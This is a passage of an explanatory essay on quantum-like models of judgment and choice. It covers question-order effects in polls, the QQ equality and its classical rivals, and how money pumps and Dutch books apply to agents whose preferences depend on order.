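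In 2014 they and two colleagues extended the test to 72 datasets, 70 of them national surveys. *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (2015) counts the baseball poll as the one exception among 73 pairs of questions, and reports that the other 72 together show no significant departure from the equality. For each national survey, Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, compare the change in "yes to A, no to B" answers with the change in "no to A, yes to B" answers when the question order is reversed. The equality requires these changes to cancel out, and their correlation across the 70 surveys was −0.82.

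Predictions this exact are rare in psychology, and few do so well. But the 72 datasets are less varied than their number suggests. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) lists 26 of them as using the same pair of questions, about the president's performance and the state of the country. Another 15 use a pair about the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. Any pair of questions with no order effect satisfies the equality automatically, so it gives the quantum model no special support.

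Boyer-Kassem and colleagues also ruled out the simplest version of the model, in which each answer is a single line on the sheet of paper. In that version, the probability of moving from "yes to A" to "yes to B" depends only on the angle between the lines, so it must equal the probability of moving from "yes to B" to "yes to A". The probability of moving from one "no" to the other must also be the same, in either order. In the 30/60-degree example, all of these probabilities are 0.75. In the Gallup poll, about 92% of people who first said yes to Clinton also said yes to Gore, but only 74% of those who first said yes to Gore also said yes to Clinton. Of the 72 datasets, 65 failed this test. The other seven showed no order effect, so they did not need a quantum model to explain them.

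The model therefore needs more dimensions, as its proponents had expected. The larger versions must still satisfy the QQ equality but not the stricter constraints on single lines, so they can fit a wider range of answers. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call for further tests that the larger versions could fail.

### Classical explanations

Data can satisfy the equality even if projection did not produce them. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) raised this objection early on and called for a stronger test, in which the quantum probabilities for particular answers are calculated and must match the observed frequencies.

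*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) proves that a simple classical model satisfies the equality exactly. In this model, people repeat their first answer to the second question with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. Suppose r is 0.5, and 50% of people say yes to Clinton and 70% to Gore when asked about them first. When Clinton comes second, half the people copy their answer about Gore and half answer afresh, so Clinton gets 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%. Gore also gets 60% when he comes second, so the gap between them disappears, as it nearly did in the real poll. People can give two different answers only when they answer the second question afresh, so the probability of different answers is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.25 whichever question comes first.

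Human data count against this habit as a general explanation. It implies that order effects are proportional to the difference between the two questions' results when each is asked first. Kang notes that Wang and colleagues tested a repetition model with this implication in their 2014 study and found a correlation of only 0.04. Repetition would also always pull the two results towards each other, but in a 1996 Gallup poll about hostility between black and white Americans, both results were higher when their question was asked second, by 12 and 10 points. In a 1995 poll on the honesty of Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap between the results was wider when each question was asked second.

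Other classical explanations remain. Kang shows that if several groups of people each satisfy the equality for their own reasons, the whole population does too, as long as the mix of groups is the same in both question orders. Poll results could therefore satisfy it without any single mechanism at work in everyone. Busemeyer and Wang report that traditional models in which people anchor on their first answer and adjust from it fail to account for the 70 surveys.

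In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, Tull and Ozawa (2026) prove more broadly that essentially any data from a sequence of decisions fits some classical model. Human order effects exclude only those classical models in which answering a question leaves the agent's state unchanged. If answering can change the state, an ordinary machine with a memory can reproduce these effects, for instance by recording its answers and using a separate set of probabilities for each possible record.

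A machine like that could fit any result, which makes it a weak explanation. The projection model has fewer free parameters and excludes most conceivable results. Tull and Ozawa outline a test that could rule out classical models entirely, using decisions that people make in parallel instead of in sequence. In any classical model of two such decisions, the correlations must stay within a limit known as a Bell inequality, so real data that exceeded it would exclude those models.

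### Asking the first question again

Suppose the agent in the 30/60-degree example says yes to A, then answers B, and is then asked A again. It says yes to B with probability 0.75, in which case it says yes to A again with probability 0.75. If it says no to B, which has probability 0.25, it says yes to A again with probability 0.25. It therefore repeats its first answer with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so more than a third of such agents would contradict their first answer by the third question.

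People often repeat their answers more consistently than the standard quantum model predicts. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, including Busemeyer, argue in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) that for a large class of questions, we should expect people to repeat their answer whatever they are asked in between, and that the model can produce this consistency only by giving up the order effect. Busemeyer and Wang later tested the point in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017). They asked 325 participants about one issue, then another, then the first again, using 12 sets of issues that had previously shown order effects. They report that the results support the quantum prediction that the second question makes the answer to the first uncertain again. The experiment supports the model on those issues, but the model still can't account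 for an issue on which people repeat their answers and the order of questions also matters.

Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, keep the quantum framework but replace the projection rule with a more general rule for how an answer changes the state. In their model, both questions use the same axes, and the order effect comes entirely from the changes of state. An agent can therefore repeat its answers and still show order effects. Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, argue that modelling the more advanced kinds of human judgment generally requires this non-projective type of measurement.

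The more general rule allows non-projective measurements, which can satisfy or violate the QQ equality. The model therefore loses its best prediction, and the 72 datasets no longer confirm anything the theory required. Fuyama and colleagues cite data on how people respond to literature that violate the equality, and the projection model cannot describe those data. Some proponents still rely on the equality, and *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a 2026 paper, presents it as a falsifiable signature of quantum-like structure. But a violation would falsify only the versions of the theory that require the equality, and those versions cannot describe all the behaviour.

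The quantum model gives a good explanation of a pattern in how order effects balance out in opinion polls, but it does not identify what happens in a person's memory or attention between two questions. In both the quantum models and the surviving classical ones, answering one question changes the state from which the agent answers the next. *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* adds that data satisfying the equality show no contextuality in the technical sense, meaning no dependence on context beyond this direct influence.

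Part of the change may also come from a shift in what the second question means. In *The rational status of quantum cognition*, Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017) treat a question that follows an incompatible one as a different question from the same words heard alone, and use this to defend quantum-like judgments against Dutch books. Where that is right, the agent is not comparing the same options in both orders, so its answers do not violate invariance.

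### From judgments to preferences

Opinions about politicians are judgments, whereas coherence arguments concern preferences. The simplest way to connect them is to treat a choice as the answer to a question such as "fast road or slow road?" and represent each option by a line. A judgment the agent makes beforehand can then change its choice.

Busemeyer and Wang describe an experiment of this kind from 2009. Participants saw pictures of faces and decided whether to "attack" or "withdraw". In one condition, they first classified each face as a good guy or a bad guy. When faces were more likely to be bad guys, participants who only made the decision attacked 69% of the time. Those who classified first attacked 41% of the faces they called good and 63% of those they called bad, or 59% overall. If the first group had silently classified the faces and then acted at the same rates, their attack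 rate would have been between 41% and 63%.

In the quantum model, a participant who does not classify the face stays undecided between the two categories. To find the probability of an attack, one adds the projections that run through "good" and "bad", then squares the sum. If the participant has to classify the face, one squares each projection before adding. The two results generally differ, just as (a + b)² differs from a² + b². Following Tull and Ozawa, one could also explain the difference classically, by supposing that being asked to classify a face changes how a participant then decides.

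In *Type Indeterminacy*, Lambert Mogiliansky, Zamir and Zwirn (2009) apply the model to preferences themselves. An agent may have no definite preference between two options until it chooses, whereas economists usually assume that a person's preferences are definite even if nobody else knows them. Choosing gives the agent a definite preference by moving its state onto the axis for the chosen option, and this can unsettle its other preferences.

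Some choices do not disturb each other. Choosing between a holiday in Tunisia and one in Italy probably does not disturb a choice between shares in two telecom companies, so the order of the two choices should not matter. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues show that if none of an agent's choices disturb one another, and the choices meet a standard consistency condition, the agent has a single preference ranking and behaves like a classical agent.

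Their example of choices that do disturb each other comes from research on dangerous industries, where employees who once judged the risks sensibly often neglect safety rules. Suppose that every worker would use safety equipment if the employer imposed a dangerous task. Suppose instead that the workers first choose between a dangerous job and a safe one, and a quarter of them choose the dangerous job. If the two questions are incompatible in the way the example assumes, only 25% of the workers who chose the dangerous job will use the equipment, while 75% of those who chose the safe job say they would. The overall share falls from 100% to 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5%. This share includes the workers who turned the dangerous job down, so reckless people choosing dangerous jobs cannot fully explain the fall. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

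Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues also describe an agent that can rank any three of the options a, b, c and d, but not all four at once. Choices from two menus disturb each other if the menus together contain all four options. The agent might choose a from {a, b, c}, then b from {b, c, d}, and then c from {a, c}. It first preferred a to c and later c to a, because ranking b, c and d in between disturbed its earlier ranking. The agent still satisfies their consistency condition, because that condition compares only consecutive choices where one menu contains the other. They see having orderly preferences within any small menu but no ranking of all the options as a form of bounded rationality.

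In *Processing Information in Quantum Decision Theory*, Yukalov and Sornette (2009) present a similar theory in which the order of decisions can matter. They hope the theory could help create artificial intelligence.

These models give the probability that an agent will pick an option, so they do not supply the preference relation ≽ of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which requires a fixed answer for every pair of options. A quantum-like agent has a fixed answer for a pair just after choosing between the two options, when it would make the same choice again. After an incompatible choice, its answer for the first pair is again only a probability.

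A trader may be able to change a type-indeterminate agent's preferences just by making offers, because each offer is a question, and accepting or refusing it can change what the agent wants when the next one arrives. To change the parcel agent's preferences, the trader would need some influence over which question that agent considers first.

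## Money pumps against an agent whose choices depend on order

The easiest agent to exploit is one that judges each offer as if it were the only choice it would ever make. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this myopic choice. A myopic agent cannot foresee a money pump, so whether it loses money depends entirely on how order affects its preferences.

### Three agents and two equal items

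Suppose an agent values items A and B at 10 dollars each, but adds 2 dollars to the value of whichever it considers last. It holds A, and a trader offers B in exchange for A and one dollar. The agent considers B last, so it values B at 12 dollars, or 11 after the fee. It values A at only 10, so it accepts. The trader then offers A back on the same terms. The agent now considers A last, so it values A more highly, even after the fee, and accepts again. It has A again but two dollars less, and the trader can keep repeating the two trades.

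*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody 2019) opens with the same pattern, in which someone pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. The standard money pump needs a cycle of at least three options, but two are enough here because the agent's preference between them reverses.

If the bonus goes to the item the agent already holds, the agent scores A at 12 while holding it and refuses to swap it for B, even for free. It accepts a swap only if the new item, after the fee, is worth over 2 dollars more than the old one. Every trade therefore leaves it better off, and no series of trades can bring it back to A with less money. But it also turns down a free swap for an item worth 11.50 dollars. If every offer is a free swap, it will always hold something within 2 dollars of the best item offered so far. It can miss out on more than that if people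 offer it cash to swap, because it would refuse 1.50 dollars to swap A for B and could miss that gain any number of times. Traders don't profit from this mistake, so they have no reason to look for it.

A third agent uses order only to break ties, taking the later of two equally good items. If A and B are each worth 10, it will swap them back and forth indefinitely for free. If the trader charges one cent, B is worth 9.99 after the fee, so the agent keeps A. If B were worth 10.05, the agent would pay up to five cents to get it but would not pay to swap back. Free swaps might still use up time or fuel, but an agent that values these will take the loss into account and refuse.

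| Rule | Equal item, free | Equal item, for 1 dollar | Item worth 11.50, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 2 for the item considered last | Swaps | Swaps | Swaps |
| Bonus of 2 for the item held | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Order breaks ties, later item wins | Swaps | Keeps | Swaps |

The blog post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* describes a borderline agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but won't pay even the smallest fee anyone could charge in practice. It would go round the cycle any number of times for free. The post calls this agent almost indistinguishable from one that values all three options equally. Gustafsson excludes such agents by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another will give up at least some small amount to get it. If that is right, a small fee can distinguish an order-dependent preference from a habit of breaking ties by position.

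### How much a trade can cost

There is a limit to what the agent with the last-item bonus can lose on each trade. Let v(X) be what item X is worth to it in dollars, leaving order aside, and let b(X) be the bonus X gets at the time of the trade, which is between 0 and d. The agent pays a price p to swap X for Y only if

$$v(Y) + b(Y) - p \;>\; v(X) + b(X).$$

Its loss on the trade is what it gives up minus what it receives, which is v(X) + p − v(Y). Rearranging the inequality gives

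$$v(X) + p - v(Y) \;<\; b(Y) - b(X) \;\le\; d.$$

So the loss on one trade is always smaller than the order effect, here 2 dollars, and n trades cost less than nd.

The trader can exploit the agent without charging a fee. Suppose the agent holds an item worth $10 and the trader offers, one after another, items worth $8.10, $6.20, $4.30, $2.40 and $0.50. Each new item comes last, so it gets a $2 bonus and scores ten cents more than the item the agent holds. After five swaps, the agent has an item worth $0.50 and has lost $9.50.

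The parcel agent may have no ranking of the roads apart from the ones it forms by thinking about speed first or safety first, so v may not exist. A similar limit still applies to a round trip. Suppose the agent would pay up to 3 dollars to move to the fast road after thinking about speed, and up to 1 dollar to move to the slow road after thinking about safety. A trader who raises the right question before each offer can collect almost 4 dollars per round trip. The 4 dollars equals the change in the price gap between the roads when the order changes, from 3 dollars in favour of the fast road to 1 dollar against it.

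The limit applies to each trade or round trip, so the total loss can grow as long as trading continues. An automated purchasing system that makes a million trades a day could lose almost 10,000 dollars a day to an order effect of one cent.

### What the exploiter needs

A trader seems to need control over the order in which the agent considers items. This is easy to get, because an offer usually comes after the item the agent already has. The pump fails if the agent looks back at its own item before answering, since that item then comes last and gets the bonus. If the agent looks back at random half the time, it still accepts half of the one-dollar offers and loses an average of 50 cents per offer. A shop that charges a dollar for exchanges and shows its goods in random order would take the same amount without trying to exploit the agent.

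The agent could instead always consider items in alphabetical order, whatever order the trader presents them in. B then always comes after A, so the agent pays for B once and keeps it. With three items, however, this remedy can create a cycle. Suppose A is worth 11.50 dollars, B 10 and C 8.50. Between A and B, B gets the 2-dollar bonus and wins by 12 to 11.50. Between B and C, C gets the bonus and wins by 10.50 to 10. Between A and C, C gets the bonus, but A wins by 11.50 to 10.50. The agent now prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, so a trader can use an ordinary money pump to take almost 2 dollars from it per round.

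A trader who does not know the size of the bonus can find it by experiment. With the original two items, the trader might charge one cent for the first swap and double the price each time the agent accepts. If the agent accepts eight offers, the last at 1.28 dollars, and refuses the ninth at 2.56, the trader has earned 2.55 dollars and knows roughly how large the bonus is.

The trader's knowledge makes it harder to call the agent irrational. Gustafsson lets the agent know the offers in advance because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. An agent unaware of its own bonus lacks a relevant fact, even though the fact is about itself. If it learns that fact, it can predict its next change of preference and plan around it instead of taking each offer as it comes.

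Since one trade costs so little, the trader also needs to come back many times. The forum discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* lists possible reasons why clear cases are hard to find. The right conditions may be too specific for an exploiter to discover, or the gain on each trade may be too small to be worth the trouble. Money pumps might also be common but hard to recognize, because people lose time, attention or status instead of cash. These are all guesses, and the last would mean that money pumps are not rare, as the first two suggest.

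### Whether memory helps

An agent that has paid ten times to swap the same two items could remember this and stop. A forum question, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, raises this objection to Gustafsson's arguments. The asker suggests that an agent with cyclic preferences could look at the whole series of offers, choose an outcome in which it has not lost money for nothing, and refuse any trades that lead elsewhere. Gustafsson's arguments rule this out through separability, the principle that only the options still ahead matter. The asker treats that principle as an assumption that agents have no memory. One respondent defends the memoryless case as a toy problem that illustrates the main issues.

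In a comment on a similar proposal, Gustafsson answers that the agent need not have a poor memory. It may remember that it could have kept A for free, but that option is no longer available, and the fact that it once was gives the agent no reason to reject the best option it has left.

Separability allows an agent to use its memories as evidence about the future, so after ten swaps with the same trader, it can expect an eleventh. But an agent that judges each offer as if it were the last won't act on that expectation. Memory can protect such an agent only by changing how it responds to the current offer, and some ways of doing this work better than others.

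Suppose the agent refuses any trade that would return an item it used to have and leave it with less money than it had then. It pays a dollar to swap A for B, then refuses to buy A back, so it loses only one dollar. The trader can get around this rule by offering new items C, D, E and so on, each worth 10 dollars. The agent is never offered an item it used to have, so the rule never applies, and every swap costs it another dollar.

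A running total of fees would work better. The agent could keep its order-dependent preferences but stop trading once it had spent, say, five dollars on swaps that gained it nothing. To avoid even that loss, it could record what each item was worth to it when the item did not come last, and check the record before every trade. But an agent that always does this ranks items the same way regardless of order, so it has given up the trait that made it exploitable. All these defences fail if the record does not last. If a software agent starts each session with an empty memory, a trader could pump it by opening a new session for every swap.

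### A change of preference instead of a cycle

The standard money pump works against cyclic preferences that stay constant. The agent with the last-item bonus does not have cyclic preferences at any moment when it trades A for B or B for A. It loses money because its preference changes between trades.

*Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) shows that the same thing can happen with three options. A flat-hunter is choosing between three flats at the same rent. Flat A is small but five minutes from work, B is larger with a fine view but an hour away, and C is the largest but faces a brick wall. At first the flat-hunter ranks C highest and A lowest, and so moves from A to B and then from B to C. The flat-hunter then comes to rank A highest and pays a 25-dollar fee to return to it. Neither ranking contains a cycle, and each is a reasonable way to weigh size, view and commute, yet a person with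 stable cyclic preferences would make the same trades. Acyclic preferences therefore protect an agent only if they are also stable.

An agent with changing preferences does not obviously lose by its own standards. Suppose the last-item agent compares A with a package of A and a bill for 1.50 dollars, and considers the package last. With the bonus, the package scores 10.50, so the agent prefers it even though it is the same item with less money. After two one-dollar swaps, the agent can still rank its position equal to its starting point. After the third, it holds B and has paid three dollars. That scores at most 9, against at least 10 for keeping A, so the agent ranks it below refusing every trade, whichever it considers last. Its strategy is dominated under both rankings only after this third swap.

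Thoma's explanation of what is wrong with a money pump also covers the first two swaps. If preferences between complete outcomes are the only standard, the preference for A over A minus a fee counts no more than any other. The loss stands out because the agent has a simpler desire, to have money, and has frustrated it for nothing in return. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, adds that preferences can misrepresent what an agent cares about, so being pumped is irrational even for someone who prefers A minus the fee to A. A bonus for coming last seems a clear example of this.

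### Whether any single choice was a mistake

An agent can lose money in this way without making a single irrational choice if rationality concerns only how its beliefs, desires and decisions fit together at a given moment. Philosophers who defend this view of rationality include Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss.

In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, Hedden (2013) adapts an example from Derek Parfit. A young, left-wing Russian nobleman knows that he will be right-wing by age 60, when he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age, he prefers to make the donation available to him, whatever he does at the other age. But the two donations cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

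Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People do not usually conclude that either prisoner is irrational, or that the two together form an irrational agent. Hedden thinks the same is true of the nobleman at 20 and at 60. At any given moment, a person can control only what they decide then, so rationality can rule out a decision but not a whole series of actions. The last-item agent is in a similar position. It pays a dollar to get B when it has just considered B, and a dollar to undo the swap when it has just considered A.

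Hedden does not excuse every loss of this kind. If the nobleman could bind his older self and knew it, he would be irrational not to. Preferences can also be irrational for reasons unrelated to losses. Nobody can have more reason to want A than B, more reason to want B than C, and more reason to want C than A, since "more than" is transitive. Similarly, nobody can have more reason to want A than B and also more reason to want B than A on the same facts. This counts against the last-item agent, because an item's place in a list is no reason to want it. Whether it counts against the parcel agent is less clear, if there is more than one reasonable way to weigh speed against safety.

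The natural reply to Hedden is that the agent as a whole is at fault. Gustafsson says that a money pump is meant to show that something is wrong with preferences that prevent the agent from making the better series of choices, not that any particular trade was a mistake. Each trade may be sensible given the agent's preferences. This reply can extend to an agent whose preferences switch foreseeably. The owner of a purchasing agent that behaved like this would send it for repair without first having to identify a bad purchase. In a later paper, Thoma also favours judging whole series of choices, and shows that once principles of rationality apply to a series, even a principle stated purely in terms of preferences can rule out being pumped.

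Doody gives a reason to distrust the feeling that a pumped agent must be irrational. In Doody's example, a game show contestant chooses between two boxes, one containing a beach holiday and the other a skiing holiday. The contestant slightly prefers the beach and adds a 50-dollar voucher to that box, then changes their mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. This looks foolish. In a second version, the contestant doesn't know which holiday is in which box, and puts the voucher in the box that probably holds the one they want. The guess turns out to be wrong, so they take the other box. This contestant loses just as much as the first but doesn't seem foolish.

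Doody's explanation is that the first contestant could have hidden the change of heart by taking the beach holiday. People depend on cooperation, so they want to look predictable and judge others harshly for failing to. An artificial agent might have no such desire, and Doody thinks we should not fully trust our intuitions about agents that are asocial or care only about money. However, coherence arguments about AI can work without these intuitions, provided that the loss is real and avoidable by the agent's own standards, and that capable systems get rid of such losses whether or not anyone calls them irrational.

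### What it takes to stop the loss

Thoma proposes a compromise between judging single choices and judging whole series. On this principle, a series of choices is irrational if it leaves the agent with less of something it wants than another series would have, all else being equal, and if the agent could have avoided such a loss through a series in which each choice suited its desires at the time. Abraham is a hard case for the principle. He sets out to sacrifice Isaac, cannot say whether obeying God matters more than saving his son, and turns back halfway. He could have stayed at home and kept his son's trust, yet it is hard to find an irrational step. Thoma therefore allows exceptions to the principle.

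Whether the last-item agent was irrational to pay depends on what the bonus is. If the agent wants A and B equally and the bonus is a quirk in how it compares them, then refusing every swap would have suited its desires throughout, and paying was irrational. If considering B last makes the agent want B more, then refusing would have gone against its desires at the time, and paying does not violate the principle.

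Thoma argues that even where the loss is irrational, the agent can avoid it without a stable ranking. Thoma discusses a person wearing a device with 1,000 settings, each slightly more painful than the last, who is offered 10,000 dollars for every step up. No single step makes a noticeable difference, so the person prefers each step to stopping, but also prefers the first setting to the last. They could avoid ending up at the last setting by refusing to go from 300 to 301 in this series, and still accept that step on another day if it were the only one offered. A stable ranking that protected them in the series would also require them to refuse the step when it was harmless.

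The last-item agent could do something similar by ignoring its bonus whenever a trader proposes a second swap. But if the flat-hunter forgets that flat A was once available for free, they may pay the fee after all, whereas someone with a stable, acyclic ranking is safe without remembering anything. Thoma does not consider this decisive, because an agent that knows in advance what it will be offered and what it will forget can prepare for both. On this analysis, the money-pump argument for a stable ranking succeeds only for agents that already want stable dispositions to choose. Thoma finds that desire understandable but denies that rationality requires it. An agent without that desire has reason to change what it does during a run of swaps, but can still let order decide between A and B everywhere else.

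## Betting losses and expected utility for a quantum-like agent

A trader can take money from a quantum-like agent by choosing when to ask it questions between trades, because the agent's state changes each time it answers. Two results that seem to offer the agent protection hold within their limits, but neither rules out this loss. One is an argument that quantum probabilities guard against Dutch books as well as ordinary probabilities do. The other is a proof that an agent with incompatible questions can satisfy axioms much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and so maximize expected utility.

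### Betting on Linda

Someone who gives an event a probability of 30% should regard 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. The Dutch book theorem applies to an agent that will buy or sell tickets at its own fair prices. If those prices break the rules of probability, a trader can put together a set of tickets on which the agent loses whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also gives the converse, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955. Roughly, if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Without the converse, the theorem would give no reason to obey the rules, because an agent that obeyed them might also face a guaranteed loss.

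People appear to break these rules in Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They tend to judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. Ordinary probability theory does not allow the first to be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

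The quantum model can make "feminist" and then "bank teller" more probable than "bank teller" alone. The idea is that people find it hard to picture Linda as a bank teller at first, but easier once they have accepted that she is a feminist, since feminists have all sorts of jobs. In the earlier drawing of the model, suppose the state is at 0 degrees, "feminist" at 30 and "bank teller" at 75. The probability of "bank teller" alone is cos²75° = 0.067. The probability of "feminist" and then "bank teller" is cos²30° × cos²45° = 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

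An agent that bets on these figures looks easy to exploit. Suppose each ticket pays $1 if its description of Linda is true. A trader sells the agent a ticket on "feminist and bank teller" for 37 cents and buys one on "bank teller" from it for 7 cents. The agent then loses at least 30 cents whatever is true of Linda. If she is both, the payouts cancel out, if she is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays, and if she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the agent loses another dollar.

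Pothos and colleagues reply that the tickets may concern different things. They treat "bank teller" after an incompatible question as a different question from "bank teller" alone. These two questions can have different answers, so the truth table has eight rows instead of four. The first four columns below are theirs, and the last shows the agent's result on the trader's two tickets.

| Bank teller (alone) | Feminist | Bank teller (after "feminist") | Feminist and bank teller | Agent's result |
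|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | −$0.30 |
| True | True | False | False | −$1.30 |
| True | False | True | False | −$1.30 |
| True | False | False | False | −$1.30 |
| False | True | True | True | +$0.70 |
| False | True | False | False | −$0.30 |
| False | False | True | False | −$0.30 |
| False | False | False | False | −$0.30 |

If there is only one bank-teller question, the first and third columns must match, and the agent loses in all four remaining rows. The expanded table includes a case in which the agent gains 70 cents, because Linda is not a bank teller when the question stands alone but is one in the context of feminism. The loss is no longer certain, so the bets are not a Dutch book.

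Pothos and colleagues also show that quantum probabilities obey each rule the Dutch book theorem requires. The probabilities are squared lengths, so they are never negative. The state has length 1, so an event that is certain has a probability of 1. Mutually exclusive answers are at right angles, so their probabilities add up by Pythagoras's theorem. The projection rule also gives the right price for a bet on B that the trader calls off unless A is true, which is the price of "A and then B" divided by the price of A.

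The last of these steps holds only for one fixed order of questions. Pothos, Waddup and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making*, therefore say the protection covers an agent that bets only on certain groups of events. The agent can bet on the four possible combinations of answers to A and then B, but it should not also bet on B asked alone as if that were the same as B asked after A.

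The earlier example with "yes to A" at 30 degrees and "yes to B" at 60 shows why. When A comes first, the agent values a ticket on "yes, yes" at 0.5625 and one on "no, yes" at 0.0625. It values a ticket on B alone at only 0.25. If the trader sells the agent the first two tickets and buys the third from it at these prices, the agent is down 37.5 cents. If all three tickets concern the same B, the payouts cancel out and the agent never gets the money back.

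The protection therefore comes from keeping separate tickets for separate contexts, and an agent can do that without quantum probabilities. Pothos and colleagues accept that an ordinary probability distribution for each context would also work. They prefer the quantum version because it constrains how the distributions relate to one another, as the QQ equality does. That constraint is a reason to prefer the quantum version as an explanation of human judgment, but it does not make a bettor any safer.

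The forerunner of this argument, *In search for a standard of rationality* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2014), suggests why an agent with limited resources might use incompatible questions. To represent ten yes/no questions as compatible, the agent would need a dimension for each combination of answers, or 1,024 in total. Incompatible questions can share far fewer dimensions. Using fewer dimensions may make the agent less accurate, so Pothos and Busemeyer suggest that quantum probability may be a form of bounded rationality.

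### Does the question really change?

Pothos and colleagues tested whether people treat the two bank-teller questions as different. They divided 1,838 online participants among six conditions. Some participants imagined 100 women who fit Linda's description and estimated how many were bank tellers, with no other question on the screen. Others answered the same question just after estimating how many were feminists, on a screen that also asked how many were both.

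The second pair of conditions worked the same way, with a dull man called Bill who might be an accountant or play jazz. The third pair involved Julie, a 17-year-old with a black belt in karate who is waiting for a bus after dark. Participants estimated how many women like Julie would be scared, alongside a question about either a lost kitten or a car speeding towards her.

All three differences were in the predicted direction and statistically significant, but small. The typical estimate, converted back from the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, rose from about 9 to 11 in 100 for Linda the bank teller, from 5 or 6 to 7 for Bill the jazz player, and from 15 to 21 for a scared Julie. The effect sizes (d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group) were 0.17, 0.18 and 0.22.

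A higher estimate does not show that the question had a new meaning, because participants who had just given a high number for "feminist" might have given a higher number for "bank teller" while understanding it the same way as everyone else. Pothos and colleagues call the result suggestive. A conclusive test would need the same people to answer in both contexts, but they might feel obliged to repeat their first answer.

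Even if people have two questions in mind, a trader may pay out on only one. In another version of the problem, people judge a Scandinavian more likely to have blond hair and blue eyes than to have blond hair. Pothos and colleagues regard this as a genuine error, because hair colour does not depend on whether anyone has asked about eye colour. Linda's job is also a matter of record. In their 2021 paper, they conclude that the usual judgment about her is still irrational, perhaps because people treat compatible questions as incompatible.

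They do offer cases in which the question changes. A baby called Eve sleeps on her front 90% of the time. When her parents check on her at 10 pm, they wake her and she tends to roll over. On such a night, she may be much more likely to be on her front at 10 and on her back at 11 than she is to be on her back at any given time on an undisturbed night. In another case, a boy hears his parents wonder whether Bubbles will have a heart attack. He thinks this very unlikely because Bubbles is his fish. If they first wonder whether Bubbles will go to the supermarket, he realizes that they mean his grandfather. Checking on Eve changes the facts, and mentioning the supermarket changes whom "Bubbles" refers to, so in both cases a bettor is right to price identically worded tickets differently.

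### An expected utility theorem

The Dutch book theorem concerns only the prices an agent puts on single events. *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty* (Danilov, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Vergopoulos, 2018) gives a full theory of preference for agents with incompatible questions. In one of its examples, a buyer may be sure that a fur coat is beautiful, think about the suffering of the animals, and then no longer be sure that the coat is beautiful.

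A lottery in this theory is a question with a prize attached to each answer. For example, a ticket might pay a dollar if the answer to A is yes and nothing if it is no. The agent is uncertain about the answers, but it has a definite preference between any two lotteries. The type-indeterminate agent described earlier, by contrast, may have no definite preference until it chooses. Danilov and colleagues give five axioms:

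- A0, no framing: the agent's preferences depend only on which answers lead to which prizes, not on how someone has written the lottery down.
- A1 to A3: preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence and continuity, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
- A4, monotonicity: replacing every prize in a lottery with one at least as good gives a lottery at least as good.

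A4 also has a classical counterpart, but classical theories usually leave A0 unstated. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and a lottery pays ten dollars on the first and nothing on the other two. One could also describe this lottery as a bet on the yes/no question "Is it the first answer?" A0 requires the agent to treat the two descriptions alike.

Classical theorists don't need a separate assumption for this, because they can express every lottery using a single list of possible states of the world. An agent with incompatible questions has no such list. The same answer can belong to many three-way questions whose other two answers are incompatible from one question to the next. A0 ensures that the shared answer has the same probability in all of them. The theorem therefore assumes a form of invariance, and the order of questions can affect the agent's preferences only by changing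 its state.

Danilov and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy A0 to A4 exactly when the agent ranks lotteries by

$$U = \sum_i u(x_i)\,\beta(P_i),$$

where xᵢ is the prize for answer i, u(xᵢ) is its utility, and β(Pᵢ) is the probability the agent gives to that answer. If the agent's state is a single arrow ψ, this probability is the squared length of the projection Pᵢψ, as before. Unless the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, its preferences determine its probabilities completely and its utilities up to the usual rescaling.

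Like the parcel agent, this agent can maximize expected utility at every moment and still have order-dependent preferences. Its utilities stay the same, but its probabilities depend on which question it answered last, so its ranking of two lotteries may also depend on that question.

### A reason for the projection rule

The projection rule has so far been an assumption borrowed from physics. Danilov and colleagues derive it from two requirements on how an agent's preferences should change when it learns something. Suppose the agent learns that the answer to A is yes.

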